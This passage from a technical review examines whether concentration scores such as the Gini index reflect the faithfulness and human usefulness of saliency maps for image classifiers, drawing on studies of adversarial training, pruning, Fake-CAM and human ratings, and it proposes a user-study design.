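The display probably put EMD at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues used histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness levels evenly to make faint values visible. This keeps the pixels' brightness ranking but removes most of the difference between a concentrated map and a diffuse one, so the people couldn't see much of what EMD was measuring.

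Xia and colleagues also trained a neural network on people's choices, and it matched those choices 88.8% of the time on the same test. They didn't test LPIPS or SSIM. Their result suggests that a learned distance can work well on maps if it is trained on maps, so refitting LPIPS to such choices might help. But a refitted LPIPS would still measure closeness to a reference, and someone would have to decide what reference a focused map should be close to.

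## Is a more concentrated map a better explanation?

A higher Gini index means that fewer pixels hold most of a map's value. Researchers often treat a higher index as a sign of quality. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together in image classifiers, uses the Gini index to measure how comprehensible its explanations are. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports the index only as a descriptive statistic and does not use it to test faithfulness. This is safer because anyone can raise a map's Gini index without learning anything about the model.

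### Raising the score for nothing

One way to make a map more concentrated is to square every value. The ten-pixel stepped map becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 400. Its Gini index rises from 0.595 to 0.84, and its effective number of pixels falls from 4.96 to 1.93. Cubing the values raises the index to 0.88, and higher powers bring it as close as we like to 0.9, the maximum for ten pixels. Insertion and deletion scores stay the same because the pixels keep their ranking.

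A faithfulness test that uses the values themselves can detect the squaring. One such test in *FRInGe* is infidelity, which adds faint random noise to the image and checks how well the map predicts the effect on the model's score:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's attribution times its noise. If the model is linear and its ten weights are the values of the stepped map, the stepped map predicts every change exactly. The table shows how other maps do for this model with noise of standard deviation 0.02, the level in *FRInGe*, after we scale each map by the constant that minimizes its infidelity.

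| Map | Gini index | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped map | 0.595 | 0 |
| Stepped map, squared | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Only the brightest pixel | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| Flat map | 0 | 0.132 |
| Blank map | none | 0.196 |

The two maps that are more concentrated than the correct one are both less faithful, and so is the flat map.

The extreme case is a map that marks only the top-left pixel of every photograph, regardless of the photograph's content or the model. At 224 by 224 pixels, its Gini index is 0.99998, the highest possible. It is also perfectly stable, since it stays the same when the image changes. If methods were ranked only by concentration and stability, this map would place above every real method. A deletion test would expose it, because all the pixels after the first are tied and would be deleted in an arbitrary order.

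### When the right map is diffuse

Suppose a classifier recognises gravel by checking each cell of a 7-by-7 grid for a pebbly texture and adding up the results. In a photograph of nothing but gravel, each of the 49 cells adds 1 to the score. The correct map is therefore flat and has a Gini index of 0.

A map that gives all 49 points to a single cell has a Gini index of 0.98. It implies that covering this cell would reduce the score to zero, but the score would fall by about 2%. Infidelity can distinguish the two maps, but a deletion test can't, because the cells are interchangeable and every order of deletion gives the same curve.

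The classifier that labelled sepia photographs "retro" is a similar case. A scene classifier could be another if it recognised a kitchen from the cupboards, tiles and lighting together.

### Training a model to give concentrated maps

Squaring a saliency map's values changes the map but not the model. Training can change the model, so a higher Gini index after training may mean that the model depends on fewer pixels.

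Chalasani and colleagues showed why adversarial training might do this, using networks with a single layer, whose output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. An adversary who can change every input by up to ε does the most damage by pushing each one in the direction that hurts the correct answer. This lowers the weighted sum in favour of that answer by

ε × (sum of the absolute weights)

With weights of 3 and 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, the loss is 0.35. The adversary can exploit every nonzero weight, so a weight is worth keeping only if its input is informative enough. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions about the data, adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of inputs whose association with the label is weaker than ε. In a single-layer network, an input with zero weight also gets zero attribution from Integrated Gradients, so the map becomes more concentrated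 for a good reason, since the model relies less on weakly informative inputs.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so the paper tests those by experiment. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and ordinary training with L1 regularisation, which directly penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The gains below are increases in the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients relative to ordinary training.

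| Dataset | Gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gain, L1 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table of features) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table of features) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

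L1 regularisation worked about as well as adversarial training on the two tables, where the models had a single layer, but had little effect on the deep image classifiers. Small weights in a deep network evidently don't guarantee a concentrated map. Adversarial training also helped when DeepSHAP, another attribution method, replaced Integrated Gradients, with gains of 0.06 on the digits and 0.08 on the clothing.

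These experiments measured concentration and accuracy but not faithfulness. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured all three. They averaged their results across 1,000 test images per dataset, using only images that every compared model classified correctly. For faithfulness, they removed pixels in order from most to least salient, filled the holes with ROAD, and measured the area above the accuracy curve, so a higher score is better. ImageNette, their third dataset, contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

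| Dataset and method | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10: gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10: Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette: gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
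| ImageNette: Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The Gini index rose in all six rows, but the size of the rise had almost no relation to the change in faithfulness. The largest rise, 0.20, came with a slight loss of faithfulness, while a rise of only 0.03 came with one of the two largest gains in faithfulness.

Bhusal and colleagues also trained adversarial models with an extra step that blurs the network's internal features. On ImageNette, this raised the faithfulness of the gradient maps from 0.13 to 0.19, but their Gini index rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. So faithfulness can improve a good deal with almost no change in concentration.

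Adversarial training reduced accuracy far more here than in the earlier experiments, from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. The maps changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, but in all six rows they became less stable by another measure, the change in the map relative to the change in the model's output.

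### Pruning

Pruning removes some of a network's weights, usually the smallest, so that it needs less compute to run. Like adversarial training, pruning changes the model and might make it depend on fewer pixels.

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette. The procedure removes the smallest weights, resets the others to their values before training, trains the network again, and repeats. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% even with 70% of the weights gone. The Gini index and faithfulness both improved, but at different levels of pruning:

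| Method | Gini index highest at | Faithfulness highest at |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
| Integrated Gradients | about 20% pruned | 50–70% pruned |

For Integrated Gradients, the Gini index had already peaked before faithfulness began to improve. Someone who chose the pruning level by the Gini index would have stopped at 20%, where the maps were about as faithful as those of the unpruned network. (What happened to the Gini index after its peak isn't clear. The results section describes a plateau, while the abstract says that heavy pruning made the maps less sparse.)

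The heavily pruned networks may be a real case where a diffuse map is correct. The paper extracted the image patches that most influenced the class "parachute". In the unpruned network, these were mostly bright canopies against a clear sky. From 30% pruning onwards, unrelated textures and water scenes appeared, and at 70% most of the top patches were mixed or irrelevant. The paper counts this as a loss of interpretability. But if the network relies on water and texture, a faithful map has to mark them and will look less focused. The Integrated Gradients maps fit this explanation because they looked noisier at 50–70% pruning but scored best on faithfulness. This evidence is weak because the patches came from only one class and nobody scored them.

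In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on traffic signs, removing 10% to 20% of the weights. On American signs with a VGG-16, pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01. Pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06 when they removed individual weights, and by 0.21 to 0.25 when they removed whole filters. Faithfulness still mostly improved.

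The same drop in concentration can accompany different results for faithfulness, most clearly in the network that had whole filters pruned before training. Its gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps both lost 0.21 on the Gini index. The SmoothGrad maps were among the most faithful in the study, while the gradient maps were the only ones from a pruned network that were no more faithful than those from ordinary training.

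Suwal and colleagues also tried adversarial training. On German signs, it raised the Gini index by 0.01 to 0.03 and gave the least faithful gradient maps. On American signs with a ResNet-18, it lowered the Gini index of the gradient maps by 0.03, but removing the most salient pixels in those maps reduced accuracy faster than for any other model, at least until half of the pixels had been removed.

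That last result may come from the network rather than the maps. Adversarial training had lowered this network's accuracy on intact images from 98.3% to 84.2%, and a fragile network may lose accuracy quickly whichever pixels are missing. To compare the faithfulness of maps from two models, we need a random-order curve for each model, so that we can subtract the accuracy it would lose with any pixels missing.

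### A trade-off between complexity and faithfulness

Even if concentration and faithfulness can vary independently, making a map tidier after training may still make it less faithful, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*.

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a network full of ReLUs has many abrupt changes of slope. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that these changes make the gradient vary rapidly from pixel to pixel, so the speckle accurately reflects how the network behaves. SmoothGrad averages the speckle away, which amounts to explaining a smoother network than the one in use.

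They measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, the strength-weighted average of the frequencies in its Fourier transform. If half of a plain gradient map's strength is at 2 cycles per image and half is at 10, its expected frequency is 6. If smoothing removes everything at 10, the expected frequency falls to 2. They use the difference between a method's expected frequency and the plain gradient's, which is 4 in this example, to estimate the "explanation gap", or how far the map has moved from the original network.

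They then replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus, a similar function with a rounded corner:

SoftPlus(x) = ln(1 + exp(βx)) / β

A small β gives a gentle bend, and a very large one gives back the ReLU. These are the results for ImageNette with β = 0.9, multiplied by 10,000:

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | SoftPlus: expected frequency | SoftPlus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
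| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

With the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave simpler maps at the price of a large gap. With SoftPlus, even the plain gradient was simpler than either of them had been, and SmoothGrad had little left to remove. On a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a gap of 0.130, compared with 0.017 for SmoothGrad. (The published expected frequency for Grad-CAM there, 1.133, is probably a misprint for 0.133, which is the gradient's 0.263 minus the gap.)

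The experiment gives good reason to think that some speckle comes from the network, and that it's better to train a smoother network than to clean up the map. The gap is much less convincing as a measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even where it fails badly, such as at a pixel whose effect on the score has levelled off. The gap also doesn't depend on location. Moving the tight blob from the dog to the ball leaves its frequencies unchanged, so a map of the wrong object can have a gap of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage.

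The trade-off they found is a possible drawback of removing speckle, not of concentrating the map. They convert the pixel values to ranks before computing the frequencies, so squaring a map of absolute values would raise its Gini index without changing its expected frequency. The training and pruning experiments suggest that whether raising the Gini index has a similar drawback depends on the model and the method.

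### Fake-CAM and the opposite failure

An extremely diffuse map can also get excellent scores. Poppi and colleagues showed this with Fake-CAM, which marks every pixel except one in a corner. The table compares Fake-CAM with the best of five real methods on each test, using VGG-16.

| Test | Fake-CAM | Best real method |
|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 0.15% | 26.13% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 45.51% | 24.75% |
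| Deletion (lower is better) | 32.87% | 8.82% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 35.70% | 47.00% |

Average Increase is the share of photographs for which confidence goes up when the model sees only the highlighted parts. Fake-CAM darkens one corner pixel, which changes the confidence by a tiny amount, presumably up about as often as down. That would explain its score near 50%. Fake-CAM beat every real method on Average Drop for all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. They write that it also beat every real method on Average Increase, but their table shows this for only four of the six.

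Deletion exposes Fake-CAM easily. Insertion is less reliable, since Fake-CAM's score on VGG-16 was better than those of three of the five real methods.

Average Drop favors maps that keep extra pixels, so Poppi and colleagues added a Complexity term to offset this. The combined score, ADCC, is low for both Fake-CAM and the map that marks only one pixel. The one-pixel map has almost no Complexity, but the model would lose nearly all its confidence if given only that pixel. With an Average Drop of 99%, ADCC could be no higher than about 3%.

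The Complexity term can also penalize a correct map. The correct map for the gravel classifier is flat, identical to Fake-CAM's except for one corner pixel, so the term would reduce its ADCC to almost zero too. Penalizing complexity is reasonable when we already know that the model relies on a compact object, but we can't use the penalty to find out whether it does.

### Which comparisons are fair

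Concentration scores support two kinds of comparison. The first applies the same method to different models. If the images and preprocessing are also the same, a higher Gini index means that the method concentrates its attribution on fewer pixels for that model. The adversarial training results are of this kind. They describe a difference between the models, and calling one model's maps better would also require a faithfulness test.

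The other compares different methods on the same model, at equal faithfulness. If two maps predict the model's behaviour equally well, the more concentrated one gives a person less to take in. Equal deletion scores aren't enough to show equal faithfulness, because a squared map always gets the same score as the original. The test should also include a measure that depends on the map's values, such as infidelity, with each map multiplied by the constant that gives it the best score. The reverse comparison is also fair: keep the same number of pixels from each map and see which set affects the model's output more.

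Exact ties are rare in practice, but a method that is both more concentrated and more faithful is better even without a tie. In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient on both scores for all nine combinations of dataset and training. It always assigns zero to black backgrounds, which probably explains some of its lead in the Gini index on Fashion-MNIST. That explanation is much less plausible for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

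## Do the scores agree with human judgement?

Human judgement can mean at least three things: how focused people say a saliency map looks, how much they like or understand it, and how well they can use it to predict what the model will do. A map can do well on one and badly on the others. Suppose a classifier's map for "dog" is the tight blob on the ball. Most people would probably call the map focused but a poor explanation. Yet it might help them correctly predict that the classifier will miss dogs with no ball nearby.

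Most of the evidence below is about whether people like concentrated maps and whether the maps help with prediction. It can't show whether a map with a Gini index of 0.8 looks more focused to people than one with 0.6.

### Predicting a classifier from its maps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on one ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50. Their analysis covers 166 people with a background in information technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. About half had no experience with saliency maps, so everyone first read an explanation of the method and had to pass a short comprehension test.

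Each person then worked through 12 classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class the classifier labels correctly. They also guessed which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. If someone estimated 65% for a class where the true figure was 80%, the error was 15 points. If they were wrong about two of the six photographs, their error rate was 33%.

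| Method | Average error in accuracy estimates | Error rate on single photographs | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust in the maps (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.98 | 3.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.91 | 3.34 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.87 | 3.41 |

Satisfaction and trust differed little between the groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups, but on single photographs their lead was significant only over LIME users.

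The study had no group that worked without maps, so it can't show that any of the maps helped. The standard ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the test photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, a lower error rate than any of the three groups had.

The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues followed the usual practice for each method. They laid the Grad-CAM heatmap over a clearly visible photograph, laid LIME's patches over a faint one, and showed Guided Backpropagation on its own. The original photograph always appeared directly above the map, but people shown Grad-CAM maps still had less to match up by eye.

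### Which way the sparseness score runs

Kares and colleagues scored the same maps with seven metrics, two of which measure how concise a map is. These are entropy complexity, where lower means more concentrated, and Sparseness, which they describe as a count of non-zero values, so lower again means more concise. By that description, the two metrics rank the three methods in opposite orders. Grad-CAM has the most concise maps by Sparseness and the least concise by entropy.

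They probably read Sparseness the wrong way round. They took it from Quantus, whose documentation defines it as the Gini index of the absolute values and treats higher scores as better. The description of an earlier release on PyPI also mentions the Gini index. Another toolkit has a score of the same name, and its documentation, DEEL-AI's *Sparseness*, also says that higher values mean more concentrated maps. If Sparseness is the Gini index, both metrics put Guided Backpropagation first, LIME second and Grad-CAM last:

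| Method | Sparseness, read as the Gini index | Entropy complexity, nats | Effective number of pixels, as a share of 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.428 | 10.49 | 72% |
| LIME | 0.556 | 10.11 | 49% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.808 | 9.30 | 22% |

The last column helps to settle the matter. The effective number of pixels can't exceed the number of non-zero pixels, so on average at least 72% of the pixels in the Grad-CAM maps must be non-zero. A Sparseness of 0.428 therefore can't be the share of non-zero pixels. It is, however, a plausible Gini index for maps this spread out. (This assumes maps of the usual size with one value per pixel.)

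The correction strengthens the study's main finding. Guided Backpropagation now scores best on five of the seven metrics instead of four, and Grad-CAM on one instead of two. Yet Grad-CAM users made the best estimates, although its maps were the least concentrated of the three.

That comparison can't separate concentration from the other differences between the methods. Kares and colleagues also looked within each method, using a separate regression for each metric. Each regression predicts a person's error on a class from the average score of the three maps they saw for that class. A negative coefficient means errors were smaller when the score was higher.

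| Method | Coefficient for the Gini index | Coefficient for entropy | Errors with more concentrated maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | −46.33* | +9.03* | smaller by both measures |
| LIME | −13.33* | −1.38 | smaller by the Gini index, no clear relation by entropy |
| Grad-CAM | +13.97 | −15.26* | larger by both measures, but significant only for entropy |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant coefficient.)

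With Guided Backpropagation, for example, estimates were about 2.3 points closer to the truth for classes whose maps had a Gini index 0.05 higher. With Grad-CAM, estimates were about 1.5 points closer for classes whose maps had an entropy 0.1 nats higher, which means the maps were more diffuse.

Kares and colleagues saw a conflict in the Guided Backpropagation results, because lower entropy seemed to help people while lower Sparseness seemed to hurt them. If Sparseness is the Gini index, both coefficients link concentrated maps to better estimates. Kares and colleagues also suggested that developers may have to choose between a good complexity score and human understanding. After the correction, only the Grad-CAM results still support that warning.

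### Twelve classes are too few

The rereading removes a contradiction, but the evidence still isn't strong. Everyone who used a given method saw the same maps for a given class, so each metric has only 12 values per method, however many people take part. The regressions account for differences in skill between people, but not for differences between classes.

Suppose people tend to guess that the classifier's accuracy is about 75% for every class. They will be 5 points off for a class where it gets 80% right and 35 points off for one where it gets 40% right, whatever the maps look like. If the second class happens to have diffuse maps, concentrated maps will seem to help people guess more accurately. With only 12 independent classes, a correlation would also have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

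Each regression contains only one metric, so it also can't separate concentration from localisation. Kares and colleagues also measured localisation, using a box around each object. Better localisation was associated with significantly smaller errors for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, and they consider this metric the closest to human performance.

But even a flat map gets a high localisation score if the object fills the photograph. Large objects could also produce diffuse Grad-CAM maps, and if the classifier does well on large objects, people who guess high will make small errors on them. Object size could therefore explain both Grad-CAM results even if the maps helped no one. The study has too few classes to test this.

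Earlier studies give little reason to expect a simple link between scores and usefulness. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested how well saliency maps helped people understand a classifier and found that the benefit varied widely between tasks. Kares and colleagues note that this study found no association between localisation and people's performance, whereas theirs did.

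Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, gave people either saliency maps or similar photographs from the training data. Overall, the maps were no more effective than the photographs, and automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found that explanations made people trust a model's predictions, even incorrect ones, and that people still had trouble telling which predictions were correct.

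Satisfaction ratings also call for caution, because a person may find a map pleasant or clear but learn very little from it. In the study by Kares and colleagues, LIME users were about as satisfied as Grad-CAM users but were worse at predicting what the classifier would do.

### What people like

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected far more ratings. Their dataset, PASTA, contains about 21,100 explanations of 1,000 images. The explanations come from 20 methods, of which 14 produce saliency maps and six list concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak". Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, which gives 633,000 ratings:

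1. Does the explanation match how you would explain the class?
2. Can you trust it?
3. Is it easy to understand?
4. Could people of different ages, countries and cultures understand it?
5. How much did it change after a slight alteration to the image?
6. How much did it change after a strong alteration?

These ratings came from only 24 people, all based in India and aged 19 to 37, who were trained for the task and attended weekly meetings about it. The paper reports that each person rated 147 explanations, but the totals imply about 4,400. With so many ratings, the averages are precise for this group, but they provide little evidence about whether other people would agree.

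None of the questions is about whether a map is focused. The third comes closest, but people may find a diffuse map easy to understand if it covers the whole object. On the first question, people give higher ratings to maps that match their own reasons, so they would probably give a faithful map of the wolf classifier a low rating.

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the ratings with several automatic scores, including the Gini index. They also trained a network to predict the ratings. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings for each question. Maximum sensitivity is a stability measure (lower is more stable), and the faithfulness test uses ROAD.

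| Question | Gini index | Maximum sensitivity | Faithfulness | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches own explanation | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Trust | −0.13 | −0.32 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Easy to understand | −0.08 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Understandable to many people | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Change after slight alteration | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Change after strong alteration | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

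People gave slightly lower ratings to more concentrated maps on the first four questions. The effect is statistically significant because thousands of maps make even a tiny correlation significant, but it has almost no practical value. The strongest Pearson correlation with the Gini index is −0.14, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in the ratings.

This isn't because people thought simplicity was unimportant. When Kazmierczak and colleagues asked some of the annotators to rank the qualities of a good explanation, they ranked trustworthiness and complexity near the top. People may want a simple explanation, but not necessarily one that concentrates its value in very few pixels. A solid highlight over a whole dog is simple to look at, but it has a lower Gini index than a few bright dots on the dog's nose.

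Another result fits this explanation. Fifteen of the annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image that they thought identified the class. The saliency inside the boxes showed no clear correlation with the ratings, but the total saliency, the saliency outside the boxes and the entropy did show some. These sums depend on how the software scales each map, so the correlations are only weak evidence that people respond to how much of the image is highlighted.

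### Differences between methods

The correlations in Kazmierczak and colleagues pool all the saliency methods and classifiers, so they don't show what happens when a single method's maps become more concentrated. The averages for two familiar methods show how little the Gini index explains by itself:

| Method and classifier | Gini index | Matches own explanation | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
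| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 3.22 | 3.67 |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 0.57 | 2.40 | 3.30 |
| Grad-CAM, ViT-B | 0.50 | 2.63 | 3.41 |
| LIME, CLIP | 0.16 | 2.75 | 3.35 |
| LIME, ViT-B | 0.15 | 3.00 | 3.55 |
| LIME, ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 2.51 | 3.21 |

The most concentrated maps in this table got the highest ratings and the least concentrated got nearly the lowest, but the ratings of the four in between don't follow the order of concentration. Preferences also depended heavily on the classifier. People preferred Grad-CAM to LIME for the ResNet-50 but LIME for the other two classifiers, although Grad-CAM had a much higher Gini index for all three.

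These figures also conflict with those of Kares and colleagues. Both groups used Quantus and a ResNet-50, but LIME is much less concentrated than Grad-CAM in this study (0.12 compared with 0.65) and more concentrated in theirs (0.56 compared with 0.43). The groups used different images, and may also have differed in how many patches LIME kept and how the software rescaled its values. If one group kept a faint positive value in every patch and the other set most patches to zero, that alone could reverse the order. Neither study is a safe basis for concluding that people do better with one method because its maps are more or less concentrated.

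### Learning to predict ratings

The trained predictor, called the PASTA-score, did much better than the Gini index. To score a saliency map, the software lays the heatmap over the image and passes the result through a network such as CLIP. A small second network then predicts the rating from the features and the class name. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested it on images and explanation methods not used in training. The figures in the table come from the version that used SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

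The predictor's correlation with the ratings was 0.50 on the first question and 0.25 on ease of understanding, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for a human annotator. But the gap between the predictor and a second, independent person is smaller than it looks, because the human figures compare one annotator's rating with the most common of the five ratings, which include that annotator's own. For example, if the five ratings are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, two of the five people match the most common rating, but only one of the ten possible pairs of people gave the same rating.

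Kazmierczak and colleagues also checked the predictor against an earlier benchmark, which compares saliency maps with the output of a network trained to imitate human ones. They describe the two rankings as consistent. Guided Backpropagation is last by a wide margin in both, but the top two methods are in a different order. RISE was clearly ahead of Grad-CAM on the earlier benchmark, while the predictor rated Grad-CAM slightly higher, at 3.15 compared with 3.11.

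A predictor of ratings is a dangerous target for designing maps. RISE makes a saliency map by hiding random parts of a photograph and giving more weight to the masks that keep the class probability high. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed the weight to

weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × class probability

With λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. With λ = 1, the map depends only on what people are expected to like, and these maps marked some regions for no apparent reason and left out others. The predictor also favours large heatmaps, which agrees with the slightly negative correlation between the Gini index and the ratings.

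### Asking people which map is more focused

A direct test would show people two saliency maps and ask which is more focused. Neither Kares and colleagues nor Kazmierczak and colleagues did this. The task is easy to run, but the choice of maps decides what the answers can show. If one map has a higher Gini index, a smaller spread and less noise than the other, every score will predict the same answer. The study needs pairs that separate the properties, such as these 100-by-100 maps:

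| Pair | Gini index | Effective number of pixels | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10-by-10 blob / four 5-by-5 blobs far apart | 0.99 / 0.99 | 100 / 100 | compactness |
| Tight blob / blurred blob | 0.99 / 0.99 | 100 / about 160 | edge sharpness |
| Tight blob / the same blob on a faint, even background | 0.99 / 0.17 | 100 / about 7,000 | concentration |
| Blob on faint speckle / blob on an even background with the same total | 0.44 / 0.17 | about 6,000 / about 7,000 | map noise |

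If people consistently choose the single blob over the four small ones, they care about compactness. In the last pair, the Gini index rates the speckled map as much more concentrated, but people may well think the map with the even background looks more focused. If they do, the index doesn't match human judgement in the situation where researchers most often use the word "sharper".

Real saliency maps show how much the properties identified with artificial maps matter in practice. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to choose the real maps. Instead of saliency maps, the study used explanations that describe how the entries in a table would have to change to get a different prediction. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues grouped these explanations by their scores on seven metrics and sampled from each group,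 so that the 85 explanations in the study covered the full range of scores. A study of focus could do the same with saliency maps, then add pairs of maps on which the scores disagree.

The wording of the question needs as much care as the maps. One group of people could answer "Which map is more focused?" and another "Which map is sharper?", both without a definition. Other groups could answer narrower questions, such as which map highlights a smaller part of the picture or which looks grainier. Comparing the groups' answers would show what people mean by "focused" and "sharper".

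Different people should answer different questions. Liedeker and colleagues asked each person to rate an explanation for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so the ratings seem to mostly reflect one general impression. Someone who had just said they liked a map would probably be more inclined to call it focused.

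### Display, sample size and analysis

People can judge only what they see on the screen, so the study should draw every map in grey on the same brightness scale, without clipping or the histogram equalisation that Xia and colleagues used. It should compute the scores from both the displayed values and the raw ones. The first round should leave out the photograph, because a highlight on the correct object may seem more focused than the same highlight on the grass. A second round could add the photograph and a colour scale to see whether the answers change.

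The number of different maps matters more than the number of people when testing whether scores correlate with human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 participants and about 24 complete sets of ratings per map, but they calculated their statistical power from the number of maps. With 25 to 30 maps per dataset, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. By the same formula, detecting 0.3 would take about 85 maps and detecting 0.2 about 194. Showing the same 30 maps to another thousand people would make each map's average rating more precise, but the correlation would still be based on only 30 maps.

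The metrics correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the correlations differed from one dataset to another. Combining several metrics gave no reliable improvement. Individual raters agreed little with one another, and even the averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. Researchers studying focus would therefore have to check that people agree about it before testing any score. They could randomly split the participants into two halves and compare the halves' choices on every pair. They could also repeat some pairs with left and right swapped to see whether each person chooses consistently.

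To find out which properties drive the choices, researchers could fit a model such as

probability of choosing map A = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

D = b₁ × (difference in concentration) + b₂ × (difference in compactness) + b₃ × (difference in edge sharpness) + b₄ × (difference in map noise)

Each difference is the value for map A minus the value for map B, and the weights b₁ to b₄ show how strongly each property affects the choice. If b₁ is near zero once the other properties are in the model, people aren't responding to concentration itself. The model should allow for differences between people and between photographs, whereas the regressions of Kares and colleagues allowed only for differences between people. It should also predict choices for photographs that weren't used to fit it.

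Comparing two scores requires only the pairs on which they disagree. If the Gini index and the entropy disagree on 60 independent pairs, one of them would have to match the majority's choice on at least 39 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If they disagree on only five pairs, the difference could not be significant at that level.

The researchers could include LPIPS if they choose its reference image, such as a blank map or a blurred copy of each map, before seeing the votes. If they tried many references afterwards and reported the best one, LPIPS would look better than it is. The pair with the speckle would be a hard test of the blurred copy as a reference.

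### Testing whether focus helps

The same project could test whether a more concentrated map helps people predict what the model will do. It could take one saliency map per photograph and raise its values to different powers. For the stepped map, taking square roots lowers the Gini index to 0.30, and squaring raises it to 0.84. The pixels keep their order and positions, so any difference in people's performance must come from how the values are spread. Comparing Grad-CAM with LIME couldn't answer the question, because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

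Each person would see only one version of a given photograph, and the versions would rotate between people. Some photographs would have no map, to provide the baseline that Kares and colleagues lacked. People would predict whether the classifier would give the same answer with a particular part of the picture hidden. Including 100 or more classes would stop a few difficult ones from deciding the result.

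The test should also include classifiers that rely on most of the picture, such as the gravel classifier. Someone who sees a small, bright highlight on a photograph of gravel may wrongly predict that hiding the highlighted area will change the classifier's answer. Using only photographs of single, compact objects would give concentrated maps an advantage.
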